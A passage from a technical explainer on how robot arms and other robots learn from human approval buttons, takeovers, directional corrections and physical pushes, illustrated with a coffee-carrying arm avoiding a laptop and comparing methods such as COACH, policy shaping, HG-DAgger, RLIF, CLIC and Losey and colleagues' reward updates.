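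| Route | Value | Advantage if the arm goes straight 90% of the time | Advantage if it takes the detour 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 3 | −0.4 | −3.6 |
| Over the corner | 5 | +1.6 | −1.6 |
| Detour | 7 | +3.6 | +0.4 |

An owner who gave feedback this way would approve of the corner route at first and disapprove of it later, as people did with the dog. The owner would also approve less of the detour as the arm learned to take it. But the dog study only partly fits this account, because people punished a dog that always took the mediocre route. That dog was doing exactly as well as usual, so its advantage was zero. People were probably comparing its route with the best one as well as with the dog's past behavior.

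The team's method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), builds on a common type of reinforcement learning in which a critic estimates whether each action went better than expected. COACH drops the critic and uses the person's feedback f instead:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The gradient ∇π(s, a) gives the direction in which to change the policy's parameters, θ, to make action a more likely in state s. Dividing by π(s, a) stops common actions from getting larger updates just because the robot tries them more often.

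Suppose the arm has two actions, the detour and the straight route, and one parameter θ, with π(detour) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). For the detour, the gradient divided by the probability comes to 1 − π(detour). At θ = 0 both actions have a probability of 0.5. If the arm takes the detour, the owner presses "good" (f = 1), and α is 0.5, then

Δθ = 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25

and the probability of the detour rises from 50 to 56 percent. If the arm had gone straight and the owner had pressed "bad", the result would have been the same. If the arm already takes the detour 90 percent of the time, one more approval raises this only to 90.4 percent. Approval never makes the approved action less likely, so the TurtleBot's unlearning can't happen in this way.

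If people's feedback matched the advantage, these updates would on average follow the slope of the expected reward, and the policy would settle at a local optimum. This guarantee is limited because the advantage depends on the policy's probabilities, which people can't see and have to guess from what the robot does.

On the real TurtleBot, COACH learned five behaviours, such as following the ball or going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, in less than two minutes each. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the software applied each button press to the robot's action about 0.2 seconds earlier and, more weakly, to the actions before that. The effect of an ordinary press halved for about every half second further back in time. The effect of a special press worth +4 took nearly four minutes to halve, so the trainer could use it to reward a whole sequence of actions.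 For example, the trainer could teach the robot to follow the ball, lead it to the cylinder with the ball, and then give this larger reward. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but neither of the two that combined several steps.

A co-author did all of this training, using strategies that COACH was designed to exploit, and the researchers hand-built the image features for the ball and the cylinder. The experiment shows that the method can run on a physical robot, but not that a beginner could train one in two minutes.

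### Approval as evidence about the right action

In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed treating each press as a "right" or "wrong" label that is sometimes mistaken. The software needs one number about the teacher, the consistency C, which is the probability that a label is correct. For each action in each state, it counts the approvals and subtracts the disapprovals to get a surplus Δ. The probability that the action is right is then

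P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If the owner has approved of the detour twice and never disapproved, the surplus is two:

C = 0.8: 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94
C = 0.6: 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69

Two matching labels from a fairly reliable teacher leave little doubt about whether an action is right, while two from a less reliable teacher leave a lot. If C, the probability that a label is correct, is 0.5, the labels carry no information and the estimated probability that the action is right is always 0.5.

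Counting labels does convert them to values, as a reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected. But the robot is not trained to maximize the total of these values. If it moves back and forth and the owner approves every forward step, the software only becomes more certain that forward is right.

Policy shaping also needs a programmed reward, which TAMER and COACH do not. The robot learns action probabilities from that reward, and the software multiplies them by the probabilities from the feedback and rescales the result. Suppose the arm's experience gives the detour 30 percent and the straight route 70 percent. Griffith and colleagues assume that only one action is right in each state, so two approvals of the detour at C = 0.8 give it 94 percent and the straight route 6 percent. Combining the two sets of probabilities gives the detour 87 percent. With the same two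 approvals at C = 0.6, the combined figure is only 49 percent.

Combining human feedback with a reward function works best when the reward function is right and the robot just needs help to learn faster. If the reward function has no term for laptops, an owner who wants a robot arm to detour around one may have to keep approving the detour to outweigh what the arm learns from practice.

The first tests used small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger and a simulated teacher whose accuracy and frequency of feedback the researchers could vary. Policy shaping did best of four methods in six of eight conditions. The comparison favoured it somewhat, because it was given the teacher's true consistency, C, while the other methods kept settings tuned for a perfect teacher. When the teacher was right 80 percent of the time but the estimate of C was 55 percent, the feedback made almost no difference.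 An estimate of 100 percent sped up learning in these games, but the researchers warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially if feedback is rare.

The method that treated feedback as reward also got stuck in loops in Frogger and Pac-Man. In Frogger, the researchers had to keep the reward for approval very small because of the loops. In Pac-Man, the player moved back and forth between two cells until a ghost came near.

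Counting labels separately for every state has the same problem with camera images as tabular Q-learning. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz use a neural network to generalise the feedback across states, but they too tested this only in simulation.

### What people do when they teach

All these methods assume that people use the buttons to judge what the robot has just done. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal ran an early test of this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, in which 18 people taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The participants could send positive or negative messages about the whole scene or about one object. On average, they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7, so not all of them were beginners.

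The instructions described the messages as feedback, but many people used the messages to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 gave rewards to the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. There was nothing to reward yet, so they must have wanted her to pick it up. For eight people, fewer than half of their messages about objects concerned the last object Sophie had used. The interface may have encouraged this, because clicking on an object is similar to pointing at it.

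This anticipatory reward is a problem for every method described so far. When a person approves of what they hope the robot will do, the software applies the approval to something the robot has already done. TAMER then predicts more approval for that earlier action, COACH makes it more likely, and policy shaping adds the approval to the wrong action's count. Policy shaping also assumes that mistakes are independent. If the person makes the same mistake twice about one action, policy shaping with C = 0.8 gives the wrong action a 94 percent probability of being right.

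Giving people separate ways to evaluate, encourage and guide a robot can help. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues) cites earlier work in which people used the evaluation button less for encouragement once they had a dedicated encouragement button. For guidance, a directional correction may work better because it shows the robot which way to go.

The kitchen study gives mixed evidence on treating approval as reward. About 70 percent of the messages were positive, and most people favoured positive messages even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. This bias can cause loops, but they are not inevitable. Sophie's software treated the messages as ordinary reward, with γ at 0.75, and 17 of the 18 people still taught her the task.

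Thomaz and colleagues also found that the number of messages per action rose over the first three quarters of training. If people's feedback followed the advantage, they should have given less of it as Sophie improved, and MacGlashan and colleagues cite several studies in which trainers did taper off. Thomaz and colleagues think people sent more messages once they realised that these were working, which took a while because Sophie rarely reacted at once. How much feedback people give may therefore depend on how responsive the robot seems, as well as on how good its policy is. COACH can cope with fewer presses as the robot improves, but it can't account for the effect of responsiveness.

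People sometimes give neither approval nor disapproval. In 2015 Cederborg and colleagues asked 26 volunteers from a university campus to rate the moves in recorded Pac-Man games, and on average the volunteers left 30 percent of the moves unrated. At first they got no instructions about silence. The researchers then told half of them that the program would take silence to mean "good" and the other half that it would take it to mean "bad", and showed both groups mirror images of the same videos. A program then learned to play Pac-Man over the course of 1,000 games, using policy shaping with C, the assumed probability that feedback is correct, set to 0.7.

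| Who rated the moves | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |

The human teachers did better than the simulated one, which was based on a single way to win and marked other good moves as wrong. Telling people that silence would mean "good" made their ratings less useful. But the program learned faster when it counted silence as "good", even from people who had been told that silence would mean "bad".

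The videos showed fairly good play, so it is hard to tell whether people stay silent when they are satisfied. In the study, marking every move "good" worked better than marking every move "bad", so counting silence as approval would have helped whatever people meant by it. The new instructions also always came after the neutral ones, so practice or tiredness may have affected the ratings. When someone is correcting a robot because it keeps failing, silence might instead mean that the person has given up.

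TAMER, COACH and policy shaping all leave the policy unchanged when nobody presses a button, so they don't use any information in the silence. COACH has the best justification for this, since an advantage near zero should produce no feedback. Policy shaping could easily be changed to count silence as approval. If each silence counts as one approval and C is 0.7, a single silence raises the probability that an action is right from 0.5 to 0.7. But the robot would then also count silence as approval when its owner has left the room. MacGlashan and colleagues describe an earlier method, SABL, that can learn how often a particular trainer gives explicit approval or disapproval, so it can treat silence differently for different people.

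### Working out which feedback to trust

The consistency C is a single number for the whole task, but a person can be right about most of the task and wrong about one part. Someone who doesn't know how far a robot's elbow bends might keep approving moves towards a position the arm can't reach. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz) introduces REPaIR, which checks for such errors by comparing the feedback with the results.

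After each attempt at the task, the software adds up the programmed reward. For every combination of state, action and feedback, it stores R_max, the best total from any attempt that included it. Its trust in an approval is

trust = (R_max − lowest R_max) / (highest R_max − lowest R_max)

and its trust in a disapproval is 1 minus this. The software keeps feedback that it trusts, reverses feedback with very low trust and ignores the rest. Suppose the stored totals run from −20 to 95, and a person disapproved of a move that was part of the attempt that scored 95. Trust in that disapproval is zero, so the software treats it as approval.

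In a simulated task of placing objects in two bins, researchers varied the share of states with correct feedback from none to all, in six steps. At each step, policy shaping with REPaIR matched or outperformed policy shaping alone for most settings of C. REPaIR also helped two methods based on TAMER when the feedback was poor, but often slowed them when it was perfect.

In another test, a real arm learned to grasp a cup using feedback from an object detector instead of a person. The feedback was sometimes wrong because the gripper hid the cup from the camera. Over five runs each, the arm scored 1,788 on average with REPaIR and 1,680 with policy shaping alone at C = 0.8. The differences in this experiment were not statistically significant (p = 0.44).

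REPaIR needs a correct reward function, so it can't be used for many of the corrections an owner would want to make. If the coffee arm's reward function has no penalty for passing over a laptop, the route over the laptop gets the highest total reward. The software would then treat the owner's disapproval of that route as unreliable and might even change it to approval.

No beginner gave the feedback in either of the experiments on physical robots, with the TurtleBot and the cup. Two of the newer systems for real robots, BlenDAgger and RoboPocket (both 2026), learn from people's steering and recorded motions instead of approval. The people who trained Chisari and colleagues' simulated arm could signal disapproval, but they could also take over and show the robot what to do.

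## What does a robot learn when a person takes over?

When a person takes over a robot arm carrying coffee, their steering shows where the arm should go instead, which a "bad" button can't do. The takeover also shows when the person objected and how long they were content to let the robot carry on. Current methods differ mainly in which of these facts they learn from.

Suppose the arm's trip across the desk takes ten steps. The policy controls the first five, and at step 5 it turns the arm towards the laptop. The owner takes over at step 6, steers the arm around the laptop through step 8, then lets go. The policy finishes the delivery in steps 9 and 10.

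### Copying the person's actions

The simplest rule is to treat the owner's three actions as the right answers. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, add steps 6, 7 and 8 to a growing set of demonstrations, discard the other seven steps, and retrain the policy on the whole set. Training of this kind usually minimises

loss = −log π(a_h | s)

where a_h is the person's action in state s. If the policy gives the owner's action at step 6 a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3. At 0.9 it is only 0.1.

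The "HG" in HG-DAgger stands for "human-gated", because the person decides when control changes hands. In the older method, DAgger, a weighted random choice determines at every moment whether the person's command or the policy's goes to the motors. People steer by noticing how the car responds, so if it follows only some of their commands, it seems to lag, and they may change how they steer. In simulated driving, collisions and road departures fell faster and more steadily with HG-DAgger than with DAgger. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the policy had control more often, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag had made the driver steer worse.

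Copying works only if the person notices danger quickly and steers well. The person may also know things the robot can't observe. If the laptop is outside the camera's view, similar images will sometimes be paired with "go left" and sometimes with "go straight", with nothing in the images to show which applies.

Kelly and colleagues also used takeovers to set a threshold for the policy's uncertainty. They trained several networks on the same data and recorded how much the networks disagreed each time the driver took over. The threshold was the average disagreement over the last quarter of these takeovers. In simulation, the collision rate was 12 times higher when the car started in situations above the threshold than in situations below it.

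### Using the steps without a takeover

Discarding seven of the ten steps wastes information, because the owner watched those steps and let them happen. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) proposes an alternative called Expert Intervention Learning, which counts any step outside a takeover as "good enough". The takeover marks the state at step 6 as bad, and the owner's steering counts as a nearly optimal way back to a good state. The software turns these judgements into limits on the robot's learned action values. The robot then only has to act well enough that nobody interrupts it, which takes less data than learning the best action everywhere. Like counting silence as approval, this goes wrong if the owner isn't watching.

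Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to take over:

P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, a_h) − average Q(s, a_r) − c)

Here a_h is what the person would do, and the average is over the actions a_r the person expects from the robot. The effort of taking over is c, and Φ turns the result into a probability, so that a result of 0 becomes 50 percent.

In the earlier example with a penalty for passing over the laptop, the detour had a value of 7 and the straight route 3. If the owner expects the arm to go straight nine times out of ten, the average value is 3.4. With c at 2, the formula gives a probability of Φ(7 − 3.4 − 2) = Φ(1.6), or about 95 percent. If the owner expects the detour nine times out of ten, the average value is 6.6 and the probability falls to about 5 percent.

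These values are unknown, but the method assumes that people are more likely to choose actions with higher values. It can therefore replace differences in value with differences in log probability under the policy being trained. A second network learns what the person expects the robot to do. Training gives equal weight to two tasks, predicting at every step whether the person took over and copying the person's actions at steps 6 to 8. When nobody takes over, the policy shifts towards the actions the person apparently expected and accepted.

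MILE assumes that the person predicts the robot's behavior accurately and decides whether to take over based only on the current state. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may instead wait to see how a mistake develops. They tested the model with ten people aged 20 to 28, who corrected a real robot arm as it put a block through a hole. The model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting "no takeover".

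Chisari and colleagues combine takeovers with a "bad" button in a method called CEILing. Each step gets a weight q, and training minimises

loss = −q log π(a | s)

The weight is 1 for an uncorrected step and 0 for a step the person rejected. For a corrected step it is α, the ratio of uncorrected to corrected steps in the stored data. In the ten-step trip this would be 7/3, or about 2.3, so the owner's three steps together count as much as the other seven. If the owner doesn't press "bad", step 5 has a weight of 1, and training makes the turn towards the laptop more likely. The button is also useful when a mistake can no longer be corrected, for example after the cup has fallen off the desk.

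The 12 untrained people in Chisari and colleagues' simulator study tried several rules, which makes it possible to compare what each kind of information adds:

| What the software learned from | Success on the four tasks |
|---|---|
| Approved steps only, with no takeovers | 32–81% |
| Takeovers only (HG-DAgger) | 66–80% |
| Takeovers and all uncorrected steps | 80–92% |
| Takeovers and uncorrected steps, minus rejected ones (CEILing) | 90–94% |

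Keeping the uncorrected steps added 9 to 15 percentage points, depending on the task. The "bad" button added another 2 to 11 points, but results varied by 5 to 12 points between users, and only five people trained the robot on each task. The less skilled trainers seemed to benefit most from the button.

In all these methods, the owner learns what the robot will do only when it moves. Supervised autonomy, an approach associated with Senft and colleagues, lets a person veto an action before the robot carries it out. Spencer and colleagues mention work on social robots in which the teacher monitors a queue of upcoming actions. The lack of a veto is better evidence of approval because the person has seen the action in advance. However, Korkmaz and Bıyık point out that conveying a robot's action without performing it is difficult and slow. An arm that chooses 20 actions a second would leave the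 owner 50 milliseconds for each veto. The approach makes more sense for slow, high-level actions such as "fetch the tomato".

### Penalising the step before the takeover

People can often spot a mistake that they can't correct well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake at the last moment rather than avoid the situation.

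RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) therefore learns from when the person takes over. The step just before the takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. In the desk example, the penalty falls on step 5. With a discount γ of 0.9, the total future reward is −1 from step 5, −0.9 from step 4 and −0.66 from step 1. A trip that nobody interrupts scores 0, so the robot can learn to avoid the whole approach to the laptop. The owner's steps stay in the data with a reward of 0, and the robot can learn from them without treating them as the best possible actions.

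The owner has to take over when the robot is doing badly, but doesn't have to steer well. The takeovers also have to reflect everything that matters. An arm that stands still scores 0 as well, so the owner has to take over when it stalls.

Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated people whose judgement was better than their steering. In a task where a robotic hand had to turn a pen, RLIF reached 64 percent and HG-DAgger 29 percent when the simulated person could reach only about 10 percent of an expert's score. With a simulated person at 90 percent, RLIF reached 88 percent and HG-DAgger 73 percent. When the takeovers came at random, RLIF's score with the weakest simulated person dropped to 28 percent.

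The theory explains the difference. Let V* be the value of the best policy, V_judge the value of the policy that the person uses as a standard when judging the robot, and V_steer the value of how the person steers. The shortfall of the trained policy is then at most

RLIF: min(V* − V_judge, V* − V_steer) + δε/(1 − γ)
Copying: V* − V_steer + δε/(1 − γ)

The last term is the same in both limits and grows with the size of the mistakes the person tolerates (δ) and with how often the learned policy departs from the person's (ε). If the best policy is worth 10, the person's standard is worth 9 and their steering is worth 4, the first term is 1 for RLIF and 6 for copying. These are worst-case limits, so they don't guarantee that RLIF will do better in a particular case.

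RLIF may also need more data. When Korkmaz and Bıyık gave several methods the same small number of simulated takeovers, RLIF matched MILE at inserting a peg but was unreliable on the other tasks. They suggest RLIF had too few samples to learn from.

### Storing the takeover as experience

If the robot already has a programmed reward for its task, the takeover doesn't need a special label. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced a system called HIL-SERL that works this way. *ReF-HIL* (2026) describes it as storing both demonstrations and takeovers in replay buffers, which hold past steps. The learning algorithm is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from an action no matter who chose it. The owner's detour shows the robot a way to succeed that it might have taken a long time to find by trial and error.

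*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) uses takeovers to improve π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA is a large pretrained policy that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. π0.5 plans several actions at a time, called a chunk. Suppose the arm had planned steps 6 to 10 as one chunk and its owner took over for the first three. The software would replace those three actions with the owner's, keep the last two, and store the result. For each new move, the VLA generates several chunks, and a small second network produces a limited edit of each. A critic trained on the stored data then picks the most promising candidate.

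Like policy shaping, this approach depends on a correct reward function. If the arm receives a reward of 1 when the cup arrives and 0 otherwise, neither the laptop nor the takeover reduces its reward, so further training could undo the correction.

Another VLA, π*0.6, also uses teleoperated corrections. Dong and colleagues describe its training as offline, meaning it learns from data collected beforehand. The model uses advantage conditioning, in which the network's training input includes a measure of how much better than usual a recorded action was.

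The table shows what each method does with the same ten steps.

| Method | Steps 1–4 | Step 5: turn towards the laptop | Steps 6–8: owner steers | Steps 9–10 | What it assumes about the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Discarded | Discarded | Copied | Discarded | Reacts quickly and steers well |
| Expert Intervention Learning | Good enough | Good enough | State at step 6 is bad; owner's actions are nearly optimal | Good enough | Takes over whenever the robot isn't good enough, and recovers well |
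| MILE | "No takeover" | "No takeover" | "Takeover", and copied | "No takeover" | Predicts the robot well and weighs the benefit against the effort |
| CEILing | Weight 1 | Weight 1, or 0 if rejected | Weight 2.3 | Weight 1 | Rejects what they can't correct |
| RLIF | Reward 0 | Reward −1 | Reward 0 | Reward 0 | Takes over when the robot does badly, but needn't steer well |
| HIL-SERL and EXPO-FT | Task reward (0) | Task reward (0) | Task reward (0) | Task reward (1 on arrival) | Shows actions that help the robot earn the task reward |

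### Turning "further left" into a target

An owner who can't steer the arm around the laptop may still be able to tilt a joystick to the left. This gives a direction but no distance, so the software has to supply one:

target = robot's action + e × direction

Here e is a small fixed step. Suppose the action is the arm's sideways movement in millimetres, with left as positive, and e is 1. If the arm moves −2 and the owner signals "left", the target is −2 + 1 = −1. The software can then train the policy on this target as if the owner had demonstrated it.

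The trouble starts when the policy improves. Suppose the best movement is 4, and further corrections have brought the arm to 3. The old target of −1 is still in the data and now pulls the arm to the right, although the owner has only ever asked for left. Earlier methods often had to keep only recent corrections for this reason. (Their name is also COACH, here short for Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans, but they are unrelated to MacGlashan and colleagues' method.)

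*From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2026) avoids the contradiction with a method called CLIC, which treats a correction as a set of acceptable actions. In the simplest version, the set contains every action closer to the target than to what the robot did. The first correction then allows any movement above −1.5, including 3, so it no longer pulls the arm back. If the owner says "left" again at 3, the new set is everything above 3.5. If the arm later overshoots to 6 and the owner says "right", that correction allows everything below 5.5. Together, the corrections leave the range from 3.5 to 5.5, which contains the best movement.

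For a robot that moves in several dimensions, this simple rule would accept half of all possible actions, so CLIC can narrow the set to a cone around the direction of the correction. A takeover gives a distance as well, and the set becomes a ball around the person's action. If the robot moved −2 and the owner steered 4, CLIC might accept anything from 1 to 7. Shrinking the ball to a point gives ordinary copying. Training raises the total probability of the actions in the set:

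loss = −log π(a is in the set | s)

Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeated corrections in one state eventually leave only optimal actions. One condition is that every set contains at least one optimal action. A single correction in the wrong direction, such as "right" instead of "left", can violate this condition, so CLIC gives the sets soft edges to keep one wrong correction from ruling out an action completely. People seldom correct a robot twice in exactly the same state, so the method relies on the network to generalize corrections to similar states. In Li and colleagues' tests in simulation and on real robots, CLIC was competitive with the best existing methods when corrections were accurate and much more robust when they were noisy or gave only a direction.

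Directional corrections can also train a separate model of the person. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, train a network to predict the correction φ(s, a) that a teacher would give to any action. The software then applies this prediction repeatedly:

new action = old action + φ(s, old action)

The refinement stops when the changes become very small or after a fixed number of rounds. The refined actions can guide a robot's exploration while it learns, or adjust a finished policy without changing its parameters.

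In simulation, speeding up learning by the same amount took five times as many approval labels ("good" or "bad") as directional corrections in a billiards game, and almost ten times as many when a four-legged robot had to find its way to a goal. This supports the idea that a directional correction carries much more information than an approval label. However, software gave both kinds of feedback, and people may mix up directions more often than "good" and "bad".

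Directional corrections fixed some of the same simulated robot's problems but not others. When the researchers rotated its distance sensor by 15 degrees, its success rate dropped from 93 to 72 percent, and 500 corrections raised it to 82. Corrections also taught the robot to pass obstacles on a preferred side 96 percent of the time, up from 48, with no loss of success. But in a building with doorways and narrow corridors, which were not in its training, corrections made it worse. When the software could turn the robot's actions by any amount, its success rate fell from 68 to 61 percent and collisions rose from 4 to 21 percent. A route planner that could also turn the actions by any amount reached 93 percent, so large improvements were possible, but the network had not learned them. The paper's tables call these corrections "human feedback", but according to its text, simulated teachers provided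 all the labels except those for the real robot.

### Results on physical robots

| Study | Task | Result | Human time or data | Who corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | Steering a real car around simulated parked cars | No collisions or road departures in a short test | 10,000 recorded actions, then up to 2,000 in each of five rounds | A "human expert" |
| Spencer and colleagues | Driving without collisions | Learned from scratch | About one minute of control | A "human expert" |
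| Chisari and colleagues | Reaching, pushing a box, picking up a cube, pulling a plug | 98%, 78%, 98% and 80% | 18 to 41 minutes per task | Not identified |
| Luo and colleagues | Inserting a peg; unfolding a cloth | 100%; 95% | 20 minutes for the peg; seven rounds for the cloth | An "expert user" |
| Korkmaz and Bıyık | Putting a block through a hole | 80% | 12 corrected attempts, after 120 demonstrations | Not identified |
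| Schiavi and colleagues | Walking through obstacle courses | Few collisions; no success rate | 500 directional corrections in under 40 minutes | The authors |
| Dong and colleagues | Eight tasks, such as flipping an egg and putting a flower in a bottle | 30 out of 30 on each | 19 minutes of robot data on average, plus any demonstrations | A "human operator" |

None of these results clearly came from beginners. HIL-SERL's corrections probably also came from people who knew the system well, since the paper credits three of its authors with running the experiments. The closest to a beginner study on a physical robot is Korkmaz and Bıyık's test with ten people. The participants' takeovers were used to retrain the policy, and most participants rated the method's effectiveness and speed as adequate. But the paper doesn't report their experience with robots or the success rates of the policies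 they trained.

The times are also hard to compare. Luo and colleagues' 20 minutes include computation and resetting the robot. Dong and colleagues' 19 minutes seem to cover only the robot's movements. Their robot took 8,000 to 20,000 steps per task at ten steps a second, or 13 to 33 minutes. If the VLA could not already do a task reasonably well, Dong and colleagues first trained it on demonstrations until it succeeded about 40 percent of the time. Thirty successes in a row is impressive, although a policy that succeeds 90 percent of the time would achieve this in about one of every 24 sets of 30 trials.

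The driving results are the least certain. On the real car, plain imitation led to one collision and six road departures, DAgger to one of each, and HG-DAgger to none. Kelly and colleagues caution that there was too little driving to draw statistical conclusions.

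## How do pushes and choices between two motions change the robot's goal?

Someone who shoves a robot arm away from a laptop probably wants it to avoid laptops on other desks too. A policy that copies the shoved movement may not learn this. The software can instead treat the shove as evidence that the reward function is wrong and revise it. It can do the same when a person watches two motions and picks the better one. The person doesn't need to steer the robot well to give either kind of feedback, but the software must infer why they preferred one motion to the other.

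### From a push to new reward weights

The most common way to make an arm respond to pushes is impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if springs held it to its planned path. It gives way when somebody pushes it and returns to the same path when they let go. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argue that people often push a robot because it is doing the task wrong, so the robot should learn from the push. The paper extends work they published in 2017 and 2018.

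Their reward function is a weighted sum:

R(path) = θ · Φ(path)

Φ lists the path's features, such as its length and its distance from a laptop, and θ gives the weight of each feature. The robot can measure the features but isn't given the weights the person would choose.

A push moves the arm at only one point, so the software first estimates the whole path that the person wanted. It spreads the push along the planned path, so that nearby points move too while the start and end stay in place. It then compares the features of the two paths:

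new θ = θ + α[Φ(pushed) − Φ(original)]

The step size α sets how much a single push can change. This rule follows from assuming that the person considers the pushed path better than the original and that the right weights are probably close to the old ones. The software therefore looks for the weights that maximise

θ · [Φ(pushed) − Φ(original)] − |θ − old θ|² / (2α)

and setting the derivative to zero gives the update.

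Suppose the features are distance from the laptop and path length. The original path has the values (0.1, 0.8) and the pushed path has (0.3, 0.9). The weights start at (0, −1), so the arm's only goal is to keep its path short. The difference between the paths is (0.2, 0.1), and α is 5, so the push changes the weights by 5 × (0.2, 0.1) = (1.0, 0.5).

| | Weights (laptop distance, length) | Reward of original path | Reward of pushed path |
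|---|---|---|---|
| Before the push | (0, −1) | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| After updating both weights | (1.0, −0.5) | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| After updating only the laptop weight | (1.0, −1) | −0.70 | −0.60 |

Updating both weights makes the arm favour the pushed path, but it also halves the penalty on long paths, which the person did not intend. The pushed path was longer only because it went around a laptop. Two more pushes with the same effect would bring the length weight to +0.5, and the arm would then earn reward for taking long routes.

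Losey and colleagues instead update only one weight per push, the one for the feature that the push changed most. In this example that feature is the distance from the laptop, so the weights become (1.0, −1). The arm still favours the pushed path, and it penalises long paths as much as before. A later push can change a different weight.

Losey and colleagues kept the length weight fixed in their own simulations, so this particular side effect could not occur, but the same problem arose between other features. They simulated a person who wanted the cup closer to the table but also tended to pull it towards their own body. On average, this person had to correct the arm at 5.24 time steps when it updated all the weights and at 3.56 when it updated only one.

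The arm can change course mid-task because it plans its path with an optimiser instead of a trained policy network. The optimiser needs only the new weights, with no retraining.

Changing the reward also saves the person work. In another simulation, the person wanted the arm to keep coffee away from a laptop, and the arm did so on its own after four pushes. When the software only bent the planned path in the direction of each push, each push fixed just one stretch of the path, so the person had to push more often.

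### What people achieved by pushing

Losey and colleagues tested the method with ten people aged 18 to 34 from the University of California, Berkeley. A real seven-jointed arm carried a cup but tilted it, lifted it too high or moved it over a laptop. People pushed with less force and for less time when the arm learned from their pushes than when it used impedance control alone, and the arm came closer to doing the task correctly. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the learning arm's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for impedance control, but they did not find it more predictable. One participant thought that a hard enough push sometimes switched the arm into another mode.

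A second study, with 12 people, compared the two update rules. In one task the arm carried the cup too high, so only one weight was wrong. In the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle, so two weights were wrong.

When both weights were wrong, updating one at a time brought the final weights significantly closer to the correct ones. When only the height was wrong, updating one weight protected the cup's angle, which was already right, but the arm learned the correct height less well. This may be because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the software updated the angle and ignored the height. The laptop example also has just one wrong weight, so the evidence for updating a single weight there is weaker than the arithmetic makes it seem.

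In both tasks, updating one weight led to fewer changes in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo. But they did not push significantly less or feel significantly more successful at teaching the task.

The participants were new to this robot, but all ten people in the first study and 11 of the 12 in the second had technical backgrounds. The researchers also chose the correct path and showed it to them beforehand. In the second study, they explained which features the arm's model included and how it would learn from a push. Someone at home would have to decide what they wanted while the arm was moving, without knowing any of this.

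Both rules treat each push separately. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) extends the approach to several connected pushes, which could help when one push only makes sense together with the next.

### When the robot has no feature for the problem

The main objection to this approach is that the robot may have no feature for what the person cares about. Suppose the coffee arm has features only for laptops and path length, and its owner pushes it away from a passport. If the push also moves the arm further from a laptop, the software raises the laptop weight. The arm then avoids laptops more than the owner wants and still carries coffee over passports.

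Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, propose that the robot should judge how well any feature it knows explains the push, and learn less when none does. They assume that people don't waste effort. If someone wants the cup lower, they will push it more or less straight down. The software therefore compares the actual push u with the weakest push u* that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

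β = k / [2λ(|u|² − |u*|²)]

Here β is the robot's confidence that its features explain the push, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is how much the person minds effort.

For example, take an arm that moves in a plane (k = 2), with λ = 1 and the cup's height as the only known feature. If the person pushes down with 3 units of force and sideways with 0.5, |u|² is 9.25. A push of 3 units straight down would have lowered the cup just as much, so |u*|² is 9 and β is 4. If the sideways force is 3 units instead, |u|² is 18 and β falls to 0.11. The stronger sideways push suggests that the person wanted something other than a lower cup.

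To interpret β, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from people whom they had told what to correct. They therefore knew which pushes the robot's features could explain, and could estimate how likely each value of β was in either case. For a reward function, the update then becomes

new θ = θ + p × α[Φ(pushed) − Φ(original)]

where p is the probability that the known features explain the push. If p is 1, this is the ordinary update of all the weights. If the push away from the passport changed the features as in the earlier example, but p was only 0.1, the weights would move from (0, −1) to (0.1, −0.95). The original path would still have the higher reward, and the arm would return to it.

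In an example from Bobu and colleagues, a person pushed a robot arm to keep a mug upright, but the only feature the arm could learn about was its distance from the table. With the ordinary update, the arm learned a false preference about the table and its path began to oscillate. With the confidence estimate, it learned much less from these pushes and moved smoothly. It still did not learn to keep the mug upright, because it had no feature for the mug's angle.

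For tasks that people and robots do together, Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could also stop and ask what the person meant. The person might then supply the missing feature or say which weight to change.

They tested the same idea on demonstrations. Twelve people guided a real arm by hand as it carried a cup past a laptop. When the robot had a feature for distance from the laptop, the software gave the correct weights a high probability and a fairly high confidence. A simulated demonstration kept the cup away from a person's body, for which the robot had no feature. The software then spread probability almost evenly over all possible weights, at the lowest confidence.

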